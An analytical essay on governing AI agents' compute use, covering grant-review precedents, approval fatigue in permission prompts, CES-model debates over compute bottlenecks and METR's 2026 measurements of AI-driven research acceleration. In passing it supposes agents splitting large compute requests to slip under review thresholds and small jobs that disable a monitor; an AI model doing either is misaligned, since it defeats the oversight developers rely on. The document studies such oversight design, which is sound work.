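| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | Eligibility and suitability check | Anytime |
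| Discover | 1,500,000 | One page | Eligibility and suitability check | Anytime |
| Accelerate | 3,000,000 | Up to three pages | Panel judges merit | Anytime |
| Maximize | None; ACCESS awards time on specific machines | Up to ten pages | Panel judges merit | Every six months |

A credit is worth about one hour on one processor core, and an hour on a GPU uses more credits, according to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*. According to the documentation for Jetstream2, a system researchers can use through ACCESS, awards under 3,000,000 credits may bypass the allocations committee. The panel review for Accelerate requests is therefore presumably lighter than the one for Maximize requests.

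ACCESS also makes it hard to avoid review by splitting a large request into small ones. According to ACCESS's *Prepare Requests*, the total credits for one funding award can't exceed the Accelerate limit. An AI developer would need a similar limit, because an agent could otherwise split a 3,000 GPU-hour request into five jobs of 600 and stay under a threshold of 750.

The largest requests for computing time in the United States go to INCITE, a Department of Energy program. It allocates up to 60 percent of the time on Aurora and Frontier, two of the world's fastest supercomputers, according to the *INCITE 2027 call for proposals* (2026) from OLCF, the Oak Ridge facility that operates Frontier. For the 2026 awards, panels of experts from each scientific discipline spent four months assessing the proposals, while the facilities separately checked whether each project was technically ready to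 run. Researchers submitted 143 proposals for more than 141 million node-hours (one node-hour is one server running for one hour), and 75 projects received time (OLCF, 2026). Even among these projects, INCITE looks more closely at the larger requests. It expects most awards to fall between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours, and its *Call for Proposals* tells applicants who want more to be very explicit about why.

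So graded review can work for years, and reviewers can turn down nearly half of the large requests. But ACCESS and INCITE review whole projects, and a team with an allocation can run many jobs without returning to the panel for each one. The precedent therefore supports giving a team or an agent a compute budget after a careful review of its plans, but it offers much less support for approving large jobs one by one.

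AI companies also work much faster. INCITE can take four months because it allocates time for the following calendar year, and the machines keep running other projects in the meantime. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two months after GPT-6 Astra. An experiment that waited four months for approval could easily be about a model the company had already replaced.

Requiring a ten-page proposal also discourages frivolous requests, because a scientist has to spend days writing it. An agent can write ten pages in minutes, so if an AI developer copied the INCITE forms for its agents, the reviewers might receive thousands of polished proposals instead of 143. The length of a proposal would then no longer show that anyone thought the experiment was worth the effort.

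### Spending limits inside companies

Companies set similar limits on spending. A factory manager can usually replace a broken pump without asking, but needs headquarters' approval for a new production line. Economists have tried to explain when this arrangement makes sense.

*Capital Budgeting and Delegation* (Harris and Raviv, 1998) models senior managers who can either investigate a proposed project, at a cost, or let the manager below them decide. They delegate more when investigation costs more, which is the effect of w in the review rule. Delegation works because the lower manager wants roughly, but not exactly, what the senior managers want.

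*Optimal Design of Internal Capital Markets* (Malenko, 2011) derives an arrangement very close to the one in the scarcity argument. In the model, a division manager likes running a large division and so wants to invest too much. Only she sees which projects come up and how good they are, but headquarters can pay to audit any of them. Under certain conditions, the best system gives her a spending account that grows over time. She chooses projects below a threshold and pays for them from the account. Headquarters audits every project above the threshold and pays for it in full.

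The spending account is important to this result because it is limited, so a manager who spends it on a poor small project has less left for good ones. A developer that approved every small job without review and set no limit on the total would copy only half of this arrangement, and its agents would have little reason to save compute. Giving each agent 10,000 GPU-hours a month and reviewing every job above 750 would be much closer.

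An AI agent resembles a division manager in some ways. It may know more than its supervisor about which experiments it tried and how promising they looked. It may also ask for too much compute if it is trying to solve its own task and isn't affected when other teams get less. In an earlier paper, *The Capital Budgeting Process* (1996), Harris and Raviv show that information and incentive problems can make a company invest too little when capital is most productive. For an AI developer, this could mean refusing good experiments when more compute would help most.

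The comparison is weakest on the similarity of preferences. A company has usually known its manager for years, can see her record and can fire her, but whether an AI agent wants roughly what its developer wants is one of the main open problems in AI safety. These models also assume that the worst a manager can do with a small project is waste the money, so they don't justify delegating a small job that could disable a monitor.

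If headquarters delegates because investigation takes a lot of work, it should delegate less once automated review reduces that work. The theory therefore doesn't predict that small jobs will always go through unreviewed.

### People approve small requests by habit

So far we have treated r as fixed, but it probably falls when a reviewer has to answer too many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this "approval fatigue", meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running commands or changing files.

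Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove they are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. But about 62 percent of users have at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment, without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent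 after they had seen 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may be more careful when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also makes the classifier and published the results to explain why it was turning the classifier on by default. But even if the real catch rate were several times the measured 13.6 percent, people would still miss many dangerous commands.

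Judging an experiment is a different skill from spotting a dangerous command, so a developer can't use these rates to estimate r for compute requests. They do show how much fatigue could matter. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.05 in the first example, the threshold would rise from $1,500 to $15,000. A developer that lowered its threshold to catch more waste would send its reviewers more requests, and they might then catch less waste, even in large runs. Letting small jobs through may therefore protect the review of large ones, as well as saving reviewers' time.

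People seem to take more care with larger decisions. Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3 percent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but users evidently read many of the plans. A proposal for a 5,000-chip run is much more like a plan than a shell command. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production systems.

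A developer could use this by asking people to review a group of small jobs as one plan. Together, the 500 one-hour runs from the opening example cost $1,000. If they all test the same bad idea, all 500 are wasted. With λ at 3, the group is above the $500 threshold even though each run is far below it, so one person should read a page about what the runs are for.

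## How far would fixed compute hold back research done by AI?

In the review rule, λ is the value of compute divided by its price, and the examples set it at 1 or 3. Once agents supply most of the cognitive labor, λ will depend on how well labor can make up for a shortage of chips. Both sides of the dispute about AI research analyze this with a standard economic formula, and much of their disagreement is about one number in it.

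### A formula with a ceiling

Economists call the formula the CES production function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution":

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is experiment compute and L is cognitive labor. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labor. The disputed number is ρ (rho), which measures how easily one input replaces the other. Many papers instead give the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). The inputs are complements, like trucks and drivers, when ρ is negative (σ below 1), and substitutes when ρ is positive (σ above 1). At ρ = 0 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^α · L^(1−α).

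This example sets K and L to 1 today, so Y is also 1, and uses Forethought's value of 0.5 for α. K then stays fixed while labor grows. With ρ at −0.4, L^ρ falls from 1 to 0.40 when labor grows tenfold and to 0.06 when it grows a thousandfold. As L^ρ approaches zero, only the compute term is left, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ), which here is 0.5^(−2.5), or about 5.7. Progress could therefore be at most about 5.7 times as fast as today, however many agents the developer ran. If ρ is 0 or above, adding labor can speed up progress without limit.

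The table gives the pace of progress relative to today, with compute fixed.

| Cognitive labor | ρ = −0.4 (σ = 0.71) | ρ = −0.2 (σ = 0.83) | ρ = 0 (σ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Ceiling | 5.7 | 32 | none |

The columns differ little at first but greatly later. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, which is a generous assumption, labor there would have grown about fourfold. The formula then gives a speedup of 1.8 at ρ = −0.4 and 2.0 at ρ = 0, and nobody can measure research progress precisely enough to distinguish the two. A developer could therefore automate a good part of its research before finding out whether fixed compute limits the speedup to a low level.

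### What a GPU-hour becomes worth

The formula also gives the value of a little more compute relative to a little more labor:

[α/(1−α)] · (L/K)^(1−ρ)

With α at 0.5, the first factor is 1. After a thousandfold increase in labor, one more unit of compute is worth 1,000 units of labor at ρ = 0, about 4,000 at −0.2 and about 16,000 at −0.4. So the stronger the complementarity, the more labor a developer should be willing to use to avoid wasting a GPU-hour. Wasting a tenth of all experiment compute would slow progress by about 5 percent at ρ = 0 and 9 percent at −0.4. At −0.4, it would be very hard to make up the loss with more agents, because doubling the labor again would add only 4 percent to the pace, while doubling the compute would add 91 percent.

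Most of this labor would come from agents, though, so the comparison mainly gives a developer reason to have agents check experiments at length. Having plenty of agents doesn't make a person's time less scarce. Whether human review is worth the time depends on how much progress an extra GPU-hour adds, and on that measure the order of the columns reverses. The same thousandfold increase in labor multiplies the progress from an extra GPU-hour by about 9 at ρ = −0.4, but by 32 at ρ = 0, because agents that can work around a shortage make more progress with each chip.

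The second step of the scarcity argument, that each large run displaces valuable work, therefore doesn't depend on a strict compute bottleneck. Chips become more valuable in every column of the table, as long as a unit of progress is worth as much to the developer as before.

### Estimates from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected figures on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

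Their method relies on prices. A company that wants a certain amount of research at the lowest cost will use more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and σ measures how strongly it responds:

ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/r) + constant

H is human labor, w is the wage and r is the price of compute. When compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, σ is 1 if the company ends up with ten times as much compute per employee, 2 if it ends up with 100 times as much, and 0 if compute per employee doesn't change.

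Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per employee grew by more than the price change would explain at σ = 1. The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, which makes compute and labor good substitutes. In the CES formula with α = 0.5, this estimate implies that a thousandfold increase in labor would make progress about 330 times faster. With that much labor, wasting a tenth of the compute would slow progress by less than 0.2 percent.

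But researchers may need experiments close in size to the newest models, and the newest models kept growing. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu therefore replace compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

E = x · (research compute)/(training compute)

The factor x accounts for extrapolating from smaller runs. If runs at a thousandth of full size accurately predict full-size results, x is 1,000. The price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages because experiments had to grow along with the models. Yet the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, as expected if labor couldn't replace the experiments. In this version, the estimate of σ is −0.10.

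| Input alongside labor | Estimate of σ | Standard error | Standard error allowing for uncertain data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0. At exactly 0, extra labor without extra near-frontier experiments would add nothing. Even with the larger standard errors, the first estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the second is more than two below it, so noise is unlikely to explain the gap. The estimates differ because the scarce input is defined differently in the two versions. Whitfill and Wu don't settle which is right. The baseline has somewhat better data, but if it were correctly specified, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the result.

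The data on research compute are the weakest. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. A later estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI, in which final runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute that year, implies that research used far more compute than training, although the two sources may define training differently. If the true ratio never changed, using the wrong one does no harm, because it only shifts the constant in the equation. If it did change, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong because it measures the effect of the number of near-frontier experiments, which a fixed ratio makes the same every year.

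The headcounts also include product and operations staff, many of the wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips each company used is partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to the labor before 2025, an assumption they consider borderline for 2024.

Software-driven acceleration depends heavily on which of the two versions is right. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, progress on a fixed stock of chips can keep accelerating as long as better algorithms add research effort faster than new ideas become harder to find. If σ is below 1, progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. In that case, a fixed human staff could have set off the acceleration without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

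Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which calls the earlier findings inconclusive. It proposes that developers give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute, or at least ask managers how much faster their teams would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Developers could learn a lot about α from the managers' answers, but very little about ρ. With balanced inputs, doubling the labor speeds up progress by 38 percent at ρ = −0.4 and by 41 percent at ρ = 0, and no manager can guess precisely enough to tell the two apart. To learn ρ, a developer would have to vary labor at least tenfold while holding compute fixed, which was hardly practical with human researchers but is practical with agents.

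### Do factories tell us anything about AI research?

Before anyone had estimates for AI research, people argued from estimates for other industries. Forethought quotes researchers at Epoch AI who cited a study by Oberfield and Raval, which put σ between labor and capital in US manufacturing at 0.7. That corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI argued that complementarity this strong would make a software-driven acceleration die out before efficiency had improved tenfold. Economists' estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15, which would cap AI progress at between 2 and 100 times its present pace.

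Tom Davidson, who wrote the Forethought note, accepts that a ρ of −0.4 gives a ceiling of about six, but he doubts that a number from factories applies to AI research.

One of Davidson's objections is that the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of only about two in the studies he has in mind, while the dispute about AI concerns increases of a thousandfold or more. This seems right, but it applies equally to his own preferred values and Epoch AI's, since nobody has tested the CES formula over such a range.

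Evidence from factories also shows the effect of adding workers, rather than of making them smarter or faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at the company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but better researchers could plausibly make faster progress with the same chips, because a poorly chosen experiment uses as many chips as a well-chosen one.

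A third reason is that estimates over longer periods tend to put ρ closer to 0. The economist Charles Jones suggests that this is because people eventually invent production methods that suit the inputs they have. In manufacturing that can take decades. Davidson thinks fast agents could reorganize AI research in days or weeks, in which case the short-run bottleneck would hardly matter. But if it took large experiments to show that the new methods worked, the reorganization would have to wait for chips too.

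Davidson also argues that the real input is the number of experiments, which grows as better algorithms reduce the compute each one needs. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, that number doesn't grow if each experiment has to be a certain fraction of the final training run, because better algorithms make that run more effective in the same proportion.

Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so near-frontier experiments have become rarer over the past decade, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. It isn't clear that these experiments have become rarer. A commenter on his note pointed out that a company can raise its spending on models a hundredfold and still put half of its compute into experiments at a thousandth of full size. Davidson answered that developers have probably scaled up their largest runs faster than their total compute,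 but said he wasn't confident. In a separate piece, Epoch AI also treats the need for large experiments as a crux of the debate, and thinks a software-driven acceleration is less likely if the benefits of the most important advances appear only at large scale.

Davidson gives two further arguments for his preferred range. First, the CES formula treats research as limited by its weakest link, but there may be several routes to better AI, such as scaffolding or cleverer experiments, and only one has to avoid the bottleneck. Second, after talking to researchers about what they could do with unlimited labor, he considers an implied ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. A ceiling of 30 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.2, so he concludes that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

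Davidson derives ρ from a judgment about the ceiling, which reverses Epoch AI's method of deriving the ceiling from a measured ρ. His range is therefore about as reliable as his sense of what unlimited labor could achieve. He acknowledges this and suggests that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

Within Davidson's range, a compute bottleneck would have little effect until cognitive labor had grown by several factors of ten. He sees a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) will grow at least 100,000-fold in less than a year without more hardware. He adds that he may not disagree with Epoch AI about this likelihood.

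### Are labor and compute in balance today?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, raised a different objection in the comments on the Forethought note. He argued that setting K and L to 1 with α at 0.5 assumes that today's developers happen to have labor and compute in balance. He imagines a world with the same chips but only one researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times slower than a normal person. Bob could use the same formula to reach the absurd conclusion that billions of superintelligent colleagues would speed up his work only a few times over. A company with today's staff and a single abacus could reach the same absurd conclusion about getting modern chips.

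Greenblatt estimates that since 2012 the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and human labor by three or four. If the two are in balance today and ρ is −0.4, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that doubling the number of researchers would have sped up progress by about 1 percent. That is hard to believe of a field that was changing so quickly.

Davidson agreed that this counts strongly against the simple version of the model, and said it moved him further towards a ρ above −0.2. The objection is less damaging if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments. Their number has changed little in a decade, and he guesses that labor, adjusted for falling average quality and duplicated effort, has grown only about tenfold. A tenfold change in the ratio of labor to experiments makes compute more of a constraint without making labor useless. He also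 defended the assumption of balance by noting that developers pay very high salaries while their researchers keep asking for more chips. That is good evidence that both inputs are useful at the margin, but it doesn't establish that they are equally useful.

An older guess gives compute the larger weight. In a 2024 podcast interview, Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, said that ten times the compute would make work on Gemini, Google's main AI model, perhaps five times faster. That implies an exponent of about 0.7 on compute, since 10^0.7 is about 5. In the CES formula with α at 0.5, ten times the compute gives at most 3.2 times the speed unless ρ is positive. At ρ = −0.2, a fivefold speedup requires an α of about 0.75.

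A higher α makes a dramatic difference to the ceiling on what labor can add:

| ρ | Ceiling with α = 0.5 | Ceiling with α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| −0.2 | 32 | 4.2 |
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 18 |

Douglas was making an offhand guess about one program, before agents did much of the work, but spending figures roughly match it. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget well, each input's share of spending equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves about two thirds for compute, some of it used in final runs. On these numbers, α matters as much as ρ, which Forethought describes as more important, and a sceptic could accept Davidson's whole range for ρ and still expect a low ceiling at its lower end.

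Greenblatt suggests that someone who believes in low ceilings would do better with a model in which more compute always helps but the speedup from labor cannot exceed some multiple. Such a model would suit the scarcity argument well, since chips would always be worth guarding. He doubts that the multiple is as low as ten, because it would be a strange coincidence if the gains from better researchers stopped at exactly the level OpenAI has now. This argument resembles the slow-corporation thought experiment, and Davidson calls it probably the strongest one against the near-frontier version of the model.

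Time could also limit how fast research goes. If experiments have to follow one another and each takes weeks, a developer can't speed them up by adding agents, and adding chips helps only if it shortens the runs. Davidson thinks this will slow research somewhat but doesn't expect it to prevent a large acceleration. It would matter to the scarcity argument because a badly chosen four-week run would waste four weeks as well as compute.

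### When better AI feeds back into research

The calculations so far take the extra labor as given. In practice, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues model this loop and ask when it would produce a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster without any growth in human labor or training compute. The more common phrase is "recursive self-improvement", but two of these researchers complain in a note published by METR (2026) that people define it very differently.

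In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per point of AI capability) × (capability gained from better algorithms)

They set the first number at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their estimate for the third number, 6.5, means that a threefold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. The middle number therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15. If each point on the index makes research 15 percent more productive, seven points nearly triple research effort. That is about enough to triple efficiency again in the same time, even though new ideas are harder to find.

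Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff later reported that AI made them about four times as productive. If AI had not raised their productivity at all with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each point multiplied it by an average of 4^(1/16), or 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true average may be well under 9 percent. But the gains were probably rising over this period, so the latest points may be worth more than the early ones.

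A compute bottleneck weakens the middle number as labor grows. In the CES formula with balanced inputs, 1 percent more labor adds 0.5 percent to the pace of progress today. After a thousandfold increase in labor, it adds 0.2 percent at ρ = −0.2 and only 0.06 percent at ρ = −0.4. With everything else unchanged, a loop that starts out twice as strong as it must be to sustain itself would stop doing so once labor had grown about 16-fold at ρ = −0.4, or 240-fold at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = 0, it would never stop. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues consider likely.

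Training compute can be a limit as well. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for large training runs than for small ones, and illustrate it with a deliberately extreme model:

C = min(A, T) · T

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T grows. If this is right, agents could find excellent algorithms in experiments that use little compute, and the developer would still need far more chips to benefit from them. Whoever decides on the largest training runs would then control much of the effect of the agents' discoveries.

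### Agents use chips too

The CES calculations assume a developer can add labor without giving up compute, but AI labor requires running trained models (inference), which takes chips. The median OpenAI researcher's agent usage is $2,400 a day at list prices, which would rent 50 H100 chips around the clock at $2 an hour each. List prices include a profit margin, so the agents actually use less compute than that.

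Agents' share of the chips is growing fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1 percent, since it can't exceed 100 percent, but OpenAI didn't give the final figure.

Cunningham and colleagues also use this cost to estimate how much research effort rises with AI capability. In their model, this increase equals inference's share of research spending multiplied by a measure of how well better models can substitute for more copies of the same model. Older studies imply that this measure is between 0.15 and 0.3. A developer would then have to spend at least half of its research budget on running agents to reach the 15 percent threshold, and a minimum of nearly 30 percent to reach even the estimated 9 percent. Inference spending is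 probably still low, so either the reported productivity gains are too high or the older studies underestimate what better models can do.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI research when all AI labor has to run on a fixed stock of chips. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more kinds of work, and the total amount of AI labor doesn't grow. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. A self-sustaining acceleration needs both to improve fast enough.

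Tadepalli estimates that efficiency is the tighter limit. When cumulative research input doubles, AI becomes about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that an acceleration requires. Capability exceeds its own threshold by a wide margin. In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, progress accelerated in 49 percent, and efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 percent. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability. The figure also leaves out any shortage of compute for experiments, which would presumably make an acceleration less likely.

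A developer with a fixed number of chips has to divide them between running agents and running the agents' experiments, and the CES formula gives the best division. Suppose α is 0.5 and the best division with today's agents is half and half. If agents then become 1,000 times as efficient, the share of chips that should go to running them stays at 50 percent at ρ = 0, but falls to 24 percent at ρ = −0.2 and 12 percent at ρ = −0.4. The harder it is to replace experiments with thinking, the more of the chips this frees should go to experiments.

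This division may matter more than any single decision about a large run, and an approval threshold for experiments doesn't cover it. OpenAI's coding inference grew 100-fold as a share of research compute, and much of that increase presumably came from researchers starting more agents in their routine work.

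## What do the 2026 measurements show about compute as a limit?

Deciding between these formulas requires figures from inside an AI developer. In November 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, and OpenAI released new figures about its researchers. Research got faster at both companies, but both were also adding chips, so these figures are limited evidence about research with a fixed amount of compute.

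### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) took 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute figures, headcounts, staff surveys and records of spending on agents.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

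The estimate also depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analyzing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR says the estimate may be too high, partly because Anthropic's models improved unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make almost any later pace look fast. The estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates have risen further in recent months.

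METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI, as Lorica reports, and thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's employees would probably put AI's effect higher. In informal Slack polls and interviews, those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express. That was double what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers such reports hard to interpret.

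### What METR found about compute

METR is confident that the speedup was "not due to an acceleration in the scaling of training compute." In other words, Anthropic's training compute may well have kept growing, but it didn't grow faster than before, so it can't explain why progress sped up.

If so, progress from better algorithms and data must have sped up by more than the overall factor of 1.9. Suppose that half of the earlier progress came from growing training compute and that this half continued at the same pace. The other half would then have to go 2.8 times as fast, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 2.8 = 1.9.

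METR "did not see evidence for significant bottlenecks" to further progress in the next 12 months, after considering algorithmic progress, training compute, experiment compute and data. But its view of these bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its current view. The public version gives no figure for how much experiment compute Anthropic has or how fast that amount is growing.

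METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, points out that the redacted parts included the analysis of bottlenecks. Anthropic also replaced the detailed description of the data METR could see with a summary that mentions training compute and spending on agents but not experiment compute.

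Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check but argued, reasonably, that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. The redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it.

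METR also writes that a clear acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Some other input, such as AI labor or experiment compute, would probably have to grow remarkably fast to overcome both.

### Tadepalli's reply

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that experiment compute probably did grow, and that METR's 80 percent gives AI credit for its effect. He starts from a simple formula:

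progress = labor^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

This is the Cobb–Douglas case of the CES function, where ρ is 0. Tadepalli took it from Ryan Greenblatt's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research), which discusses Anthropic's claim of a fourfold productivity gain. Greenblatt says the claim could mean that AI helps as much as having every technical employee work four hours for each hour they work now. He thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

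If AI makes researchers twice as productive and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46.

But the developer now has a reason to add compute, because each chip is more useful. In this formula, the progress from one more GPU-hour is proportional to (labor/compute)^0.55, so doubling the labor raises it by 46 percent. If a GPU-hour costs no more than before, the developer should add compute until the ratio of labor to compute returns to its original value, which means doubling the compute too. That multiplies progress by another 2^0.45, or 1.37, for a total speedup of 1.46 × 1.37 = 2.

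Measured in logarithms, the labor accounts for 55 percent of this speedup and the compute for 45 percent, whatever the value of K. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80 percent, attributing 44 percent of the whole acceleration to AI (0.8 × 0.55) and 36 percent to the extra experiment compute (0.8 × 0.45). The remaining 20 percent has other causes.

#### If extra compute gets more expensive

The 44 percent figure depends heavily on the assumption that each additional GPU-hour costs the same. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, reports that Tadepalli himself considers this a weak spot. To get more compute for experiments, a developer has to buy more chips or divert them from training and customers, and either may get more expensive as the developer takes more.

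If each doubling of experiment compute multiplies the cost of the next GPU-hour by 2^η, AI's share of what AI and compute contribute together is (0.55 + η)/(1 + η). With other causes still at 20 percent, the results are:

| Cost of a further GPU-hour after each doubling of experiment compute | AI's share of the joint contribution | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 55% | 44% |
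| 1.15 times as high | 63% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as high | 72% | 57% |
| 2.5 times as high | 81% | 64% |

Barlark reports Tadepalli's calculation that AI reaches 80 percent only if the cost rises by a factor of about 2.5 with each doubling. The formula gives the same result for the joint contribution. But METR's 80 percent refers to the whole acceleration, and AI would still account for only 64 percent of that.

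The second row is a problem for Tadepalli's main claim, though, that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. A cost increase of only 15 percent per doubling is enough to bring AI back to half, and costs at Anthropic could easily have risen that much. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue is growing about tenfold a year. When demand grows this quickly, moving a chip from customers to researchers can mean giving up a lot of revenue. But more revenue also pays for more chips, and nobody outside the company knows how these effects balance.

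If labor and compute are complements, more of the credit should go to compute. Barlark reports that AI's share then stays under 75 percent even if the cost quadruples with each doubling. This is because a developer whose researchers can't work without experiments will buy more of them despite the higher price.

#### Other ways to rescue the 80 percent

Perhaps Anthropic couldn't move its chips quickly enough. AI would get 80 percent of the joint contribution only if the company had made less than a third of the best adjustment after a full year. Tadepalli finds this hard to believe because he expects developers to think about compute allocation every month.

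Some evidence supports him. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, told investors that the company manages its different kinds of chips as "one fungible pool of compute", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*. Anthropic also has an agreement with AMD for up to 2 gigawatts of chips. After OpenAI restricted Astra, its other models were using most of the freed chips within a week. But those chips moved from one kind of training to another, which is easier than taking them from paying customers.

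Labor's exponent could also be higher than 0.55. At 0.9, AI would account for 72 percent of the acceleration even if compute had kept up fully, and any exponent above 0.625 would keep AI's share above half. In response, Tadepalli cites Epoch AI's estimates that staff cost less than research compute. If developers spend on each input in proportion to what it contributes, labor's exponent should be below 0.55. At one third, AI would account for only 27 percent.

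#### Did experiment compute actually grow?

The reply is weakest where Tadepalli infers the growth in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives, without any figures. Anthropic has published how it divided its research compute for only a single week in July, which can't show a trend.

The best evidence comes from the staff interviews. Barlark quotes one researcher who is "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". Another described being able to "spam 10 ideas" and see which work. Testing ten ideas takes more compute than testing one unless each test is smaller, so the remarks fit Barlark's account but don't establish it.

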